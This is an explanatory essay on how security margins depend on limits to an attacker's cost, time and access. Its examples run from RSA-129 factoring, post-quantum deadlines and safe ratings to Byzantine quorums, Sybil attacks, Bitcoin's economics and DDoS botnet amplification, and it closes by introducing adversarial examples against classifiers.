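These attacks tried keys one after another and did not rely on a flaw in the cipher. An attacker could have used the same method in 1977, and only the price of each attempt had changed. Cost had been a real limit, but it fell steadily while the key length stayed at 56 bits. The 1998 machine would take about 10^20 years to search all 128-bit keys.

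### How better algorithms broke RSA-129

RSA, which three researchers at MIT invented in 1977, uses a different kind of key. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use it to encrypt a message to that user, but only someone who knows the primes can feasibly decrypt the message. An attacker who can factor the number into these primes can therefore read the user's messages.

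Gardner introduced the system to readers of *Scientific American* in August 1977 in *A new kind of cipher*. He reported an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, that factoring a number of 125 or 126 digits would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers. The inventors offered $100 to the first reader to decrypt a message protected by a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Gardner noted that they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find a fast way to factor such numbers, but had no proof.

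Seventeen years later, about 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines spent just under 220 days collecting data for the factorisation, and a parallel computer then processed the data for 45 hours. Atkins, Graff and colleagues led the project and describe it in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. They found the two primes on 2 April 1994 and put the work at 4,000 to 6,000 mips years. A mips year is a year's work by a computer that executes a million instructions a second.

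Atkins and colleagues kept Rivest's assumption about hardware to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster computers. Rivest had imagined a machine that took a billionth of a second for each basic step, multiplying two 125-digit numbers, and such a machine was still barely conceivable in 1994. They estimated that with a newer algorithm it would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's figure. With the quadratic sieve, the algorithm they actually used, it might have finished within a day.

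Part of the gap may come from an error in Rivest's estimate. He could not recall how he had reached his figure, and Atkins and colleagues suspect that he miscounted the zeros and should have said 4 quadrillion years. Even so, better algorithms would account for a factor of about 24 quadrillion. The volunteers' computers together averaged about 8 billion instructions a second, less than 1/300 of the rated speed of Rivest's imaginary machine. More and faster computers made the project practical, but it would have been hopeless without the new algorithms.

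Computers improve gradually and mostly in public, so a defender can add bits to the key in advance to allow for it. A new algorithm can reduce the work needed to break keys of every length at once, and she has no trend to predict it from. The estimate in Gardner's column was out of date almost immediately. In their own 1978 paper, RSA's inventors used a far lower one based on a newer algorithm.

The quadratic sieve also makes the curve less steep. Atkins and colleagues give the work for numbers of several sizes.

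| Size of the number | Work with the quadratic sieve (mips years) |
|---|---|
| 116 digits | About 400 |
| 120 digits | About 825 |
| 129 digits | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| 512 bits (about 155 digits) | At least 500,000 (estimate) |

The work of factoring an RSA modulus roughly doubles with every four digits added to it. If an attacker had to try secret keys one by one, four more digits would multiply his work by 10,000. This is why RSA keys must be thousands of bits long to give the same protection as a 128-bit key in a good secret-key cipher.

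Atkins and colleagues concluded that an organisation willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months could break the 512-bit RSA keys then in common use. But they avoided a firm prediction because predictions made in 1977 had been so wrong. By 2015, factoring RSA-129 with an even better algorithm took about a day and about $30 of rented computing.

### Key sizes and quantum computers

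A large enough quantum computer would make lengthening RSA keys even less effective, by a wide margin. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a machine could factor a number in steps whose count grows roughly with the cube of the number's length, so doubling the length of an RSA key would make the attacker's work only about eight times as great. Governments are therefore replacing RSA and similar systems instead of lengthening their keys.

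Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can do this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the US government, completed its plan to replace the vulnerable public-key methods on 27 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that people may still use a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk. The most sensitive federal systems have earlier deadlines, the end of 2030 for methods that set up shared keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial products for national security systems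 must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027.

Secret-key ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best known quantum search, Grover's algorithm, needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, or about 2^64 for a 128-bit key. At a million steps a second, one machine would still take more than 400,000 years. NIST still accepts approved secret-key methods with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, and believes they meet at least the lowest of its five levels of post-quantum security. A defender who wants more security can use a 256-bit key, which raises the number of quantum steps to about 2^128.

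The deadlines come before the machine because attackers can record messages now and decrypt them later. A longer key or a new cipher protects only what people encrypt after they adopt it. The margin on a medical record or a government secret therefore has to exceed the attacker's limit for as long as it must stay confidential. NIST also notes that earlier changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years.

The replacements also depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard. In late 2026 the AI company Anthropic said an unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that Anthropic had become somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run but did not claim a practical break.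 Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan who helped assess the work, said it did not improve on existing attacks against the standards themselves. US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a security executive mentions a rumour that AI had broken 2,048-bit RSA keys. The NSA advised organisations to make their ciphers easy to replace, which it considered as important as the ciphers' strength. This is sensible advice because a defender can calculate her safety margin against known attack algorithms but can't rule out a better one.

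### Profit-limited and means-limited attackers

A work factor gives the cost of an attack, and that cost can stop an attacker in either of two ways. A profit-limited attacker, like the one in Zhuang and Bier's model, stops when the attack would cost more than success is worth to him. A means-limited attacker wants success enough to continue until he reaches the limit of his money, time or skill. If success is worth V to an attacker and he has B available, he will spend at most the smaller of V and B.

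The people behind both codebreaking projects wanted to prove a point, and would not have attempted them for profit alone. The volunteers who factored RSA-129 shared a $100 prize, which they gave away, and EFF built a machine costing almost $250,000 and won $10,000 with it. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter on computer security, ranks attackers from people who enter a system by accident up to nation-states. He generally treats attackers with more money, talent and time as more dangerous, but notes that motivation can make up for a lack of funding. A defender who considers only what a thief could earn will underestimate attackers who have other motives.

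The value of one message can be a poor guide to whether even a thief would attack, because the same machine can break many keys. A machine like EFF's could find about 77 keys a year on average, so its $250,000 cost, spread over one year, comes to about $3,200 per key before electricity and staff. A message worth $10,000 would not justify building the machine, but a few dozen such messages would. Schneider makes a similar point about software. Designing an attack can take expensive expertise or secret information, but once someone has packaged it and put it on the web, almost anyone can launch it, so the first attacker's costs are a poor guide to what later attackers will pay.

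A defender can deter a profit-limited attacker by reducing the reward as well as by raising the cost. If she changes keys often, each key he finds will unlock fewer messages, and he may decide not to search. A government that wants one particular message may pay for the search anyway, so she can stop it only by raising the cost above its budget. Atkins and colleagues had this kind of attacker in mind when they warned that some organisations with budgets of more than ten million dollars a year might think it worthwhile to break a 512-bit key. If the defender uses a 256-bit secret key and there is no shortcut, she doesn't need to know which kind of attacker she faces, because neither could afford the search.

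## Limits set by access and time: safes, password attempts and quorums

Most protections are far weaker than a good encryption key, which protects a message even from an attacker who can work on it undisturbed for the rest of his life. A patient attacker would get through them if nobody interfered. They hold because a guard arrives or an account locks before he finishes. This kind of access limit therefore depends on a second mechanism that has to work during the attack.

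### What a safe's rating means

UL, an American safety-testing company, rates safes by the number of minutes they resist attack. In the rating TL-15, TL stands for "tool" and 15 is the net working time in minutes, which includes only the time when a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. A real burglar also changes tools and stops when he hears a noise, so he needs longer. In the TL-30 test, two testers have 30 minutes of net working time, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* states that they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face.

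The rating gives the safe's capacity in minutes only against the kind of attack the testers carried out. According to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), intruders' success in a given time depends on their tools, their number and the sophistication of their attack. UL has separate classes for safes that also resist torches or explosives. Testers attack TL-15 and TL-30 safes only on the door and front face, and a safe needs the rating TL-15X6 or TL-30X6 to show that its body passed as well (UL, 2009). A burglar who can reach the back of an ordinary TL-30 safe may need less than 30 minutes to break in.

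A TL-15 safe must also weigh at least 750 lb or come with instructions for anchoring it. Otherwise a burglar could take it to a workshop, where he would have much more time to open it.

### Detection, delay and response

A safe that resists attack for 30 minutes is enough if guards arrive 10 minutes after the burglar starts. If he starts on Friday evening and nobody comes until Monday morning, he has about 60 hours, and a safe rated for 60 minutes would not stop him either.

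O'Reilly's *Access Delay*, a chapter of a textbook on physical protection, explains why owners need barriers at all. They usually can't afford to post guards beside everything valuable, so the barriers have to hold an intruder until the guards get there. First a sensor raises an alarm. An operator then checks, often on video, whether the threat is real, and guards travel to the site and stop the intruder. Sandia (2024), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, puts the operator's part bluntly in its training slides: "no assessment = no detection". The system works if

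time the intruder still needs after the alarm > time to check the alarm + time for the guards to arrive.

The left side is the capacity and the right side is the attacker's limit, both in minutes. Time the attacker spends before the alarm doesn't count, because no responders are on the way yet. For this reason, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) lists "delay after detection" as a principle.

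An American military design manual, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives sample times for a break-in. The intruder climbs a fence in 8 to 10 seconds, crosses open ground at 10 ft a second, breaks through an outer door in 1 to 2 minutes and a hardened inner door in 2 to 4, and works inside for 3 minutes. With 600 ft of open ground and the midpoint of each range, the break-in takes 8 minutes 39 seconds, the total given in the manual. If each sensor raises the alarm once he is past the barrier, the operator takes 30 seconds to check it, and the guards need another 5 minutes, they arrive 5 minutes 30 seconds after the alarm.

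| Position of the first sensor | Time the intruder still needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 8 min 30 s | Guards arrive with 3 min to spare |
| Outer door | 6 min | Guards arrive with 30 s to spare |
| Inner door | 3 min | Guards arrive 2 min 30 s too late |

If the only sensor were on the inner door, a fence that took an hour to climb would not help. With the first sensor on the outer door, the system fails if the operator takes 40 seconds longer to look at the video. Moving the sensor out to the fence gains two and a half minutes and is probably cheaper than a stronger inner door.

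### Ten tries at a four-digit code

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A thief who could try one every second would need less than three hours to try them all. Locking the account after ten wrong tries reduces his chance of getting in from certainty to 0.1%, provided that the owner chose the code at random.

The counter limits the tries on each account, but a thief may not care whose account he opens. If he makes ten tries on each of 1,000 accounts, his chance of opening at least one is

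1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A six-digit code would reduce his chance to about 1%, but with 100,000 accounts it would return to 63%. He would need far fewer accounts if people favoured certain codes. If the ten most popular codes covered 5% of accounts, 20 accounts would give him a 64% chance.

The limit also weakens over time. If the counter resets every day and the owner never changes her code, the thief can try 3,650 codes in a year and has a 36.5% chance of opening that one account. The service could stop this by locking the account permanently, but anyone could then lock the owner out by typing ten wrong codes. It could also count tries from each internet address, but this limits the thief only if he has few addresses.

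These are online attacks, in which the attacker submits each guess to the service, which can refuse it. In an offline attack, he first copies the stored data and then tests guesses on his own computer. A well-designed service stores only a hash of each code, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the code but hard to reverse, so the attacker hashes every possible code until one matches. An ordinary computer can try all 10,000 codes almost instantly. Even with a deliberately slow hash that took a tenth of a second per guess, trying them all would take only 17 minutes.

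An attacker who has copied the stored data can make unlimited guesses, so only the secret's length and the computation each guess requires protect it. A defender who relies on a short code therefore has to keep the attacker from getting the stored data, just as the owner of a safe has to bolt it to the floor so that a thief can't carry it away.

### How many traitors a group can tolerate

Some systems require several participants to agree, so that an attacker who controls only a few of them achieves nothing. A quorum is the number who must agree. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* how many dishonest participants such a group can tolerate. They imagined a general who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the general is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Traitors may tell different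 people different things.

A group of three can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose the general tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the general gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack in case the general is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant whom the general tells to retreat has to retreat, so a treacherous general can make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

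With a third lieutenant, they can compare what they heard and follow the majority. In general, n participants who can't sign their messages tolerate f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Ten participants therefore tolerate three traitors, and a group needs thirteen to tolerate four.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this requirement. A traitor can no longer misreport a loyal general's order, and a general who sends conflicting orders is exposed because both carry his signature. The loyal lieutenants can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. How hard the signature must be to forge depends on the cause of the fault. Lamport and colleagues describe a simple signature, based on multiplication by a secret number, that a machine failing at random would be very unlikely to produce. They write that if a malicious person controls the machine, designing the signature becomes a problem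 of cryptography.

A defender can use the formula to calculate how many traitors her group can survive, but not to predict how many she will face. If each of ten computers failed independently with a probability of 1%, four or more would fail together about once in 500,000 cases. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all ten run can use it to take over all of them. The attacker can be held to three only if each takeover requires separate work, for example because the computers run different software and different people control them.

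### When identities are free

The generals also know how many of them there are, and a traitor can't pose as someone else. Lamport and colleagues suggested using fixed lines between computers to prevent such impersonation. On the internet, one person can join a group under many names. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) showed that this can defeat any system that relies on many independent participants.

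A system with seven honest participants can tolerate three traitors, so an attacker with one computer can break it by registering four names. With 7,000 honest participants, he needs 3,500 names. If names are free, the extra honest participants barely hinder him. An AI company that bans accounts for misuse has a similar problem if banned users can easily open new ones.

A trusted authority can solve the problem by giving each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice someone has to check this by hand or in person, and also has to find and cancel stolen identities. Designers can make a system depend on such an authority without giving it much thought. Douceur's example is a storage network called CFS, which identified each computer partly by its internet address and so relied on the bodies that hand out addresses. A proposed privacy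 feature for internet addresses, unrelated to storage, would have removed much of that protection.

Without an authority, participants can make each identity prove that it has resources of its own. Douceur describes a puzzle in which a computer must find an input whose hash ends in a certain number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking the answer still takes one step. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can support 1,000 identities. The group must also test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

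### Paying for protection with computing work

Bitcoin uses proof of work, which counts computing work instead of participants and so limits attackers by cost rather than access. Computers called miners compete to solve a hash puzzle about every ten minutes. The winner adds a block of transactions to the shared record and receives a payment. If two versions of the record conflict, miners accept the one with more work behind it. An attacker gains nothing by creating a thousand identities on his computer, because they share the same computing power. To rewrite the record reliably, he needs more power than all the honest miners together. He could then pay for goods, collect them, and replace the record with one in which he never paid.

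The economist Eric Budish objects that this protection costs too much. His argument, in *Trust at Scale* (2024), starts from the miners' payment. Suppose N units of computing power support the record, each unit costs c per block, and miners receive p per block. New miners join as long as they can make a profit, so in the long run

Nc = p.

An attacker has to outdo this power for as long as the attack lasts. If that costs him as much as the honest miners spend on k blocks, he pays kNc, which equals kp. The attack is not worth his while only if

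p > V / k,

where V is what he could gain. In Budish's main example the attack takes a little over two hours and k is about 20, so the payment per block has to exceed 5% of V. The system must make that payment every ten minutes whether or not anyone attacks, and over a day it comes to 720% of V. Protection against an attack worth $1 billion would cost about $2.6 trillion a year.

The required payment rises in proportion to the value at stake. If an attack becomes 1,000 times as profitable, the system has to pay 1,000 times as much, whereas adding ten bits to a key makes it about 1,000 times as hard to guess at almost no extra cost. Giving the miners useful work does not change this proportionality. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) models miners who can also sell the results of their computations and finds that the cost of an attack is still proportional to the value of the miners'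 reward.

In recent years Bitcoin has paid miners about $250,000 per block, which under the assumptions of Budish's main example would deter only attacks worth less than about $5 million. Far more money than that moves through Bitcoin, yet nobody has carried out such an attack. Budish suggests this is because an attacker stands to lose more than his running costs. Miners use chips that are useless for anything else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would make the attacker's chips worthless. Budish estimates that the miners' equipment is worth about $12.5 billion. Counting its loss would make protection roughly 2,500 times cheaper.

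This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, Bitcoin's safety depends on the threat of its own collapse. A collapse would also hurt honest owners, and an attacker who had bet on a fall in the price might profit from it. The courts could punish such an attacker instead, but Bitcoin's inventor wanted a system that didn't need courts.

Budish compares Bitcoin with a bank protected only by the guards at its door. An ordinary bank needs few guards because a robber also faces the police and prison. One police force can protect many banks, provided that robbers don't attack them all at once, and the threat of prison deters many crimes without the need for a trial. This shared protection is much cheaper, but it makes the bank depend on people it does not control.

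### Attacking the enforcement

If a safe takes 30 minutes to break into and the guards are ten minutes away, a burglar has a reason to attack the alarm. If he can disable it in two minutes without anyone noticing, he has all night to open the safe. The condition for protection must therefore cover the alarm as another path, and the defender has to ask how much effort it can withstand. She can treat a cut wire as an alarm, so that the guards also come when the signal stops. The generals need a similar rule because a traitor may try to prevent a decision by sending nothing. Lamport and colleagues let them treat a message as missing after a fixed time.

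The other limits have weak points of the same kind. A thief who can reset the counter after nine wrong tries has as many tries as he wants, so a longer code helps little until the defender fixes the counter. If a clerk sells false identities for $500 each, an attacker can spend $2,000 on the four he needs to defeat seven honest participants. Stronger signatures will not help against those identities until the defender stops the clerk from selling them.

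## Whether a limit on the attacker is necessary, and whether it is enough

A burglar who disables the alarm removes the limit on his own time, so even a real limit is not always enough to protect the defender. Other protections seem to work without any limit on the attacker at all. Both problems are easier to judge against a step-by-step version of the argument that a margin needs a limit:

1. The attacker chooses the load.
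2. He knows the capacity or can find it by testing.
3. He can raise the load or repeat the attempt.
4. Nothing stops him before the load exceeds the capacity.
5. Therefore the margin fails.

If a margin survives an attack, at least one of the four premises is false, but not necessarily the fourth. To show that a limit on the attacker is necessary, one has to show that when another premise is false, it is false because of a limit on attempts, cost or access.

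The first premise separates attackers from storms. Where it is false, chance determines the load and an ordinary margin works.

The second premise matters less than it seems to, because an attacker who can apply larger loads without using more resources doesn't need to know the exact capacity. Keeping the capacity secret helps the defender only if large loads take a lot of resources, or if the attacker has to find one particular value, such as a code.

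The third premise requires a load that can vary in amount, such as blast, drilling time or the number of guesses, but some protections face no such load. Physical, cost and access limits make the fourth premise false.

### Protections that seem to need no limit

Suppose a box destroys its contents after one wrong four-digit code. A thief who doesn't know the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it. His chance is that low because of an access limit, the single attempt. If the box let him keep trying, he could find the code within hours. That limit applies to each attacker separately. If 70 attackers each have one try with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about even.

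Deterrence can also stop an attacker who is able to break in. He has a reason to attack only if

sV > c + qF,

where s is his chance of success, V is what success is worth to him, c is the cost of the attack, q is the chance that the police catch him, and F is what the punishment would cost him. With a 50% chance of gaining $10,000 and a cost of $1,000, he expects to make $4,000. A 10% chance of a punishment he values at $50,000 would cost him $5,000 on average, so he stays at home. If the police catch only 5% of burglars, the expected punishment is $2,500 and he attacks. This is a cost limit, and the police enforce it. It fails against attackers whom the police can't identify, and against those who are prepared to die.

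A third kind of attacker goes elsewhere because another target is easier. Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many have poor security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that this is because someone who attacks a whole population has to make a profit on average. A few people use their dog's name as a bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts it opened are worth.

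Suppose each name costs $1 to find, one user in 1,000 has such a password, and a thief takes $500 from each account he opens. He spends $1 per user to take an average of 50 cents, so he chooses a more profitable fraud. The careless user has almost no margin. She is safe only because the thief can't cheaply tell her from the other 999, and she didn't set that cost and can't see it. If software cut the cost of finding a name to 10 cents, the attack would become profitable and all the careless users would be in danger at once. Even at $1, the cost doesn't protect a user from a neighbour who already knows her dog's name.

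Defenders can also try to repair flaws faster than attackers find them. If an attacker needs 30 days of work on one version of a program, and the developer changes it every 10 days in a way that makes his earlier work useless, he never has enough time to finish. But people often find flaws by luck. If the attacker has the same chance of finding one each day, changing the program doesn't slow him down. If he takes 100 days on average to find a flaw, and the developer closes each one 10 days after he finds it, he has a working flaw about 9% of the time. A shop that wants to keep its website running may accept that, but the owner of a secret can't, because the attacker needs to copy it only once.

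The one-time pad is the best candidate for a real exception. The sender combines each letter of a message with a letter from a random key that is as long as the message, and never uses the key again. An attacker who tries every key on a five-letter encrypted message will find one that turns it into NORTH and another that turns it into SOUTH, and he can't tell which is right, however much computing power he has. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this secrecy holds against unlimited computation.

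The third premise is false for the one-time pad because the attacker has no useful load to increase, so the pad has no margin. It is an exception to the claim that every protection needs a limit on the attacker, but not to the narrower claim about margins. Saltzer and Schroeder's program that correctly checks every request is the same kind of exception, although real programs rarely achieve this. The pad's users still depend on an access limit, because anyone who copies the key can read the message.

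A critic can object that this defence of the claim is too easy. If anything that makes an attacker hold back counts as a limit, even his lack of interest, then no case could refute the claim. The objection has some force, and the claim is useful only if it refers to limits that the defender can identify and estimate before an attack, such as a counter, a police force or the price of a search. The bombing of Khobar Towers showed that the absence of past attacks is not such a limit.

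### Ways round a real limit

A defender can be right about the limit on an attacker's resources and still lose, because she may have measured it for only one attacker, on one path, on one day. Her capacity must exceed the total load on every path for as long as the protection must last.

Even when the limit on an attacker's resources holds, he can avoid the protection that depends on it. He can use a different weapon. A barrier that stops a 15,000 lb truck does not stop an aircraft, which is why leaving aircraft out of the nuclear rule caused such a dispute. He can also go around the protected path, as a burglar does when he cuts through the back of a safe that testers attacked only from the front.

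An attacker can sometimes turn the target's own resources against it. A nuclear plant already contains radioactive material, so a saboteur needs only enough force to disable the equipment that keeps it under control. If an account locks after ten wrong codes, a stranger can shut out its owner by entering ten wrong codes. The load the attacker applies may be tiny compared with the damage, so a limit on that load gives little protection.

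An attacker's means may also grow while the defence stays the same, as the falling price of a search for DES keys showed.

A reusable break is a method that one attacker finds and others can then apply with almost no effort. Suppose a flaw in a lock takes 1,000 hours to discover. A burglar who would spend at most 100 hours on any house would not find it by working on one house alone. But if 10,000 houses have the same lock, the work comes to six minutes per house, and most burglars can wait for someone else to find the flaw. The defender therefore has to judge the lock against the most determined person studying that model anywhere, even if no such person would ever choose her house.

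Finally, attackers can combine their loads, and one person can pretend to be many, as in a Sybil attack. Combining loads matters most when the defence must withstand the total load from everyone, and denial-of-service attacks are the clearest example.

### How denial-of-service attacks add up

In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a website or network so much traffic that it can't serve its real users. In the distributed form, usually called a DDoS attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once. Attackers commonly use a botnet, a group of computers, cameras or routers that they have infected and can control remotely. The traffic that reaches the target is roughly

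N × b × A,

where N is the number of machines, b is the traffic each one can send, and A is the amplification, the amount by which other equipment multiplies that traffic. The speed of an internet connection limits b. It doesn't limit N or A.

In October 2025 Microsoft stopped an attack that peaked at 15.72 terabits (trillion bits) per second against a single address in Australia. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025) reports that the attack came from more than 500,000 internet addresses, mostly of hacked routers and cameras in a botnet called Aisuru. If each address represents one device, the average device sent at most about 31 megabits per second, which many household connections can manage and which could not have harmed Microsoft on its own.

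The person who orders such an attack doesn't need to own or infect any devices. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that the Aisuru botnet had between 1 and 4 million infected machines, and found distributors renting out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Many smaller services offer subscriptions, free trials and control panels that need little technical skill, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026). Once a botnet's operators have found a way into one model of camera, they can infect other cameras of that model and sell the combined traffic to anyone.

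#### Amplification

An attacker can also increase A by sending a small request to a public server with the victim's address forged as the return address. The server then sends its much larger reply to the victim. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, measures the gain by dividing the bytes in the reply by the bytes in the request. It lists gains of 28 to 54 for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and 556.9 for NTP, which computers use to set their clocks. These figures came from Christian Rossow, who examined many internet protocols for this weakness in *Amplification Hell* (2014).

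With an amplification factor of 556.9, an attacker who sends 100 Mbps of requests directs almost 56,000 Mbps at the victim. The real gain is smaller because CISA's ratio leaves out the addressing information in every packet, which makes up a large share of a very short request. The factor also varies with the server and the request. Netscout's *DDoS Attack Vectors* lists 160 for DNS, three times the highest value in CISA's range.

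Memcached, a program that websites use to store data for quick access, has the largest amplification factors. In 2018 attackers used it to send 1.3 Tbps to GitHub, a code-hosting service, without a botnet. Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks* puts the amplification at about 50,000. At that rate, 26 Mbps of requests would have been enough, which is less than the average device sent in the attack on Microsoft.

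Repairing the servers helps, but attackers can switch to others. Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues worked with other security specialists to reduce the number of vulnerable NTP servers by more than 92% (*Exit from Hell*). They also found millions of machines that attackers could use instead, through a different protocol, to amplify traffic 20-fold. Attackers may have made a similar switch in the third quarter of 2026, when Cloudflare (2026) saw attacks through one type of directory server fall by 99.5% while DNS amplification rose by 215%. Network operators could stop amplification at its source by refusing to forward traffic with forged addresses, but most of the benefit would go to other operators' customers.

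#### How large the attacks have become

The largest attack Cloudflare reported in 2025 reached 31.4 Tbps in November and lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026). It was about 100 times the size of the attack that made headlines in 2013.

| Date | Company or group that faced the attack | Peak (Tbps) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Spamhaus | 0.3 |
| September 2017 | Google | 2.54 |
| November 2021 | Microsoft | 3.47 |
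| May 2025 | Cloudflare | 7.3 |
| July to September 2025 | Cloudflare | 29.7 |
| November 2025 | Cloudflare | 31.4 |

The peak roughly doubled between November 2021 and May 2025, then more than quadrupled in about six months. A defender with three times the capacity needed for the May record (Yoachimik, 2025, *Defending the Internet*) would have been short of capacity by the end of September.

Cloudflare's reports on the first nine months of 2026 mention no larger attack. DigiCert's *Vercara DDoS Analysis Report* (2026) records a peak of 3.15 Tbps on DigiCert's own network in March. Both companies sell protection, so they have a commercial interest in alarming figures, and each sees only its own traffic. The US Justice Department also describes attacks of about 30 Tbps, but it thanks Cloudflare for helping its investigation, so its figure may not be independent of Cloudflare's.

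A very large margin has so far worked for Cloudflare. It claims 500 Tbps of network capacity, nearly 16 times the size of the record attack, and says it blocked the largest attacks automatically. Whether that margin is enough depends on how many devices an attacker can gather. TechRadar (2026) cites figures from the security company Qrator Labs for a botnet that grew from 1.33 million devices to 13.5 million in about a year. If each device sent 31 Mbps, the total would be about 420 Tbps.

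Nobody has reported anything close to that. An attack linked to this botnet peaked at just over 2 Tbps, so its operators either used a small part of it or got far less from each device. The networks that carry the traffic also limit an attack. Aisuru sent so much traffic through American internet providers that it disrupted their service even when they weren't the target, and traffic that clogs a provider's own lines can't all reach the victim. But this limit depends on the providers' equipment, so it rises whenever they install faster lines.

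#### Failing before the line is full

Spare bandwidth also protects only against attacks that try to fill the line. Netscout's *Attacks on Demand* (2026) warns that a service can fail while its line still has room, because the equipment runs out of capacity to track connections. A flood of very small packets can overwhelm a router in the same way. In 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in a common web protocol by sending requests and immediately cancelling them, and Google faced 398 million requests a second. A defender who measures load only in bits per second may miss these attacks.

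In carpet bombing, attackers spread the traffic over many addresses in the same network. Suppose a defender has 1,000 addresses that share a line with a capacity of 100 gigabits (billion bits) per second. She blocks traffic to any address that receives more than 1 gigabit per second, but sets no limit on the total. An attacker can then send half a gigabit per second to every address without being blocked, which adds up to 500 gigabits per second, five times what the line can carry.

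Other attackers target something the protected system depends on instead of the system itself. When Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, moved behind Cloudflare's protection in 2013, its attackers turned to the companies and exchanges that carried Cloudflare's traffic, causing major problems at the London Internet Exchange. Three years later, an attack on Dyn, a DNS company, disrupted Netflix, PayPal and many other sites that relied on it.

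#### Whether the police can restore the limit

Governments have tried to reduce N by taking control of botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes an operation on 19 March 2026 against Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices. Cloudflare suggests that the operation may explain why attacks above 1 Tbps on its network fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third.

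The timing gives this explanation little support. Cloudflare had counted about 130 such attacks in the first quarter. The number rose sixfold just after the operation, and in the third quarter it was still almost twice the first-quarter count. New variants of the botnets have also appeared. The operation may have prevented an even larger increase, but these figures can't show that.

The evidence on deterrence is similar. Police in 21 countries shut down 53 internet domains and targeted more than 75,000 customers of services that sell attacks, but made only four arrests. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic decline after a peak in April and considered the police action a possible cause. But attacks then rose from an average of about 5,300 an hour in the first half of the year to 8,200 in the third quarter. Most were the short, small attacks typical of these services. If the operation deterred customers,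 the effect either faded quickly or was too small to offset new demand.

### Four questions to ask about a limit

A defender who relies on a limit on attackers' resources can test it by asking what sets the limit, who enforces it, whether several attackers can exceed it by combining their resources, and how fast it grows.

| Limit | What sets it? | Who enforces it? | Does it add up? | How fast does it grow? |
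|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in an inspected vehicle | The largest charge a guard would miss | The guards | Yes, if several vehicles get in | Slowly, unless searches become careless |
| Ten tries at a code | A counter | The service | Not on one account, but yes across many | Not at all, unless the counter resets |
| Guesses at a 128-bit key | The cost of computing | Nobody needs to | Yes, but a million equal attackers gain only 20 bits | Steadily with hardware, suddenly with a better algorithm |
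| Traffic from one infected camera | The speed of its connection | The internet provider | Yes, across millions of devices | With faster connections and larger botnets |

If a limit adds up across attackers or machines, the defender should multiply it by the number she could face. If it grows over time, she should use its value at the end of the period she has to cover. The botnet that attacked Microsoft delivered 15.72 Tbps. If its number of devices doubled every year and each kept sending the same amount, a defence meant to last three years would need to withstand about 126 Tbps.

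If a limit on the attacker's resources needs an enforcer and the defender can't name one, she is only assuming the limit holds. She should then plan for an attacker who exceeds it, and she can decide this before doing any arithmetic.

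## Machine learning guarantees that assume a limited attacker

Researchers in machine learning have proved that some classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, withstand every attack up to a stated size. These proofs establish the defender's capacity, but they don't show that the attacker has to stay below it. In most cases the attacker's limit is assumed, just as the officers at Khobar Towers assumed a bomb of a certain size.

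### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the best-known kind. A network correctly labels a picture of a panda, an attacker changes the picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then gives a wrong label.

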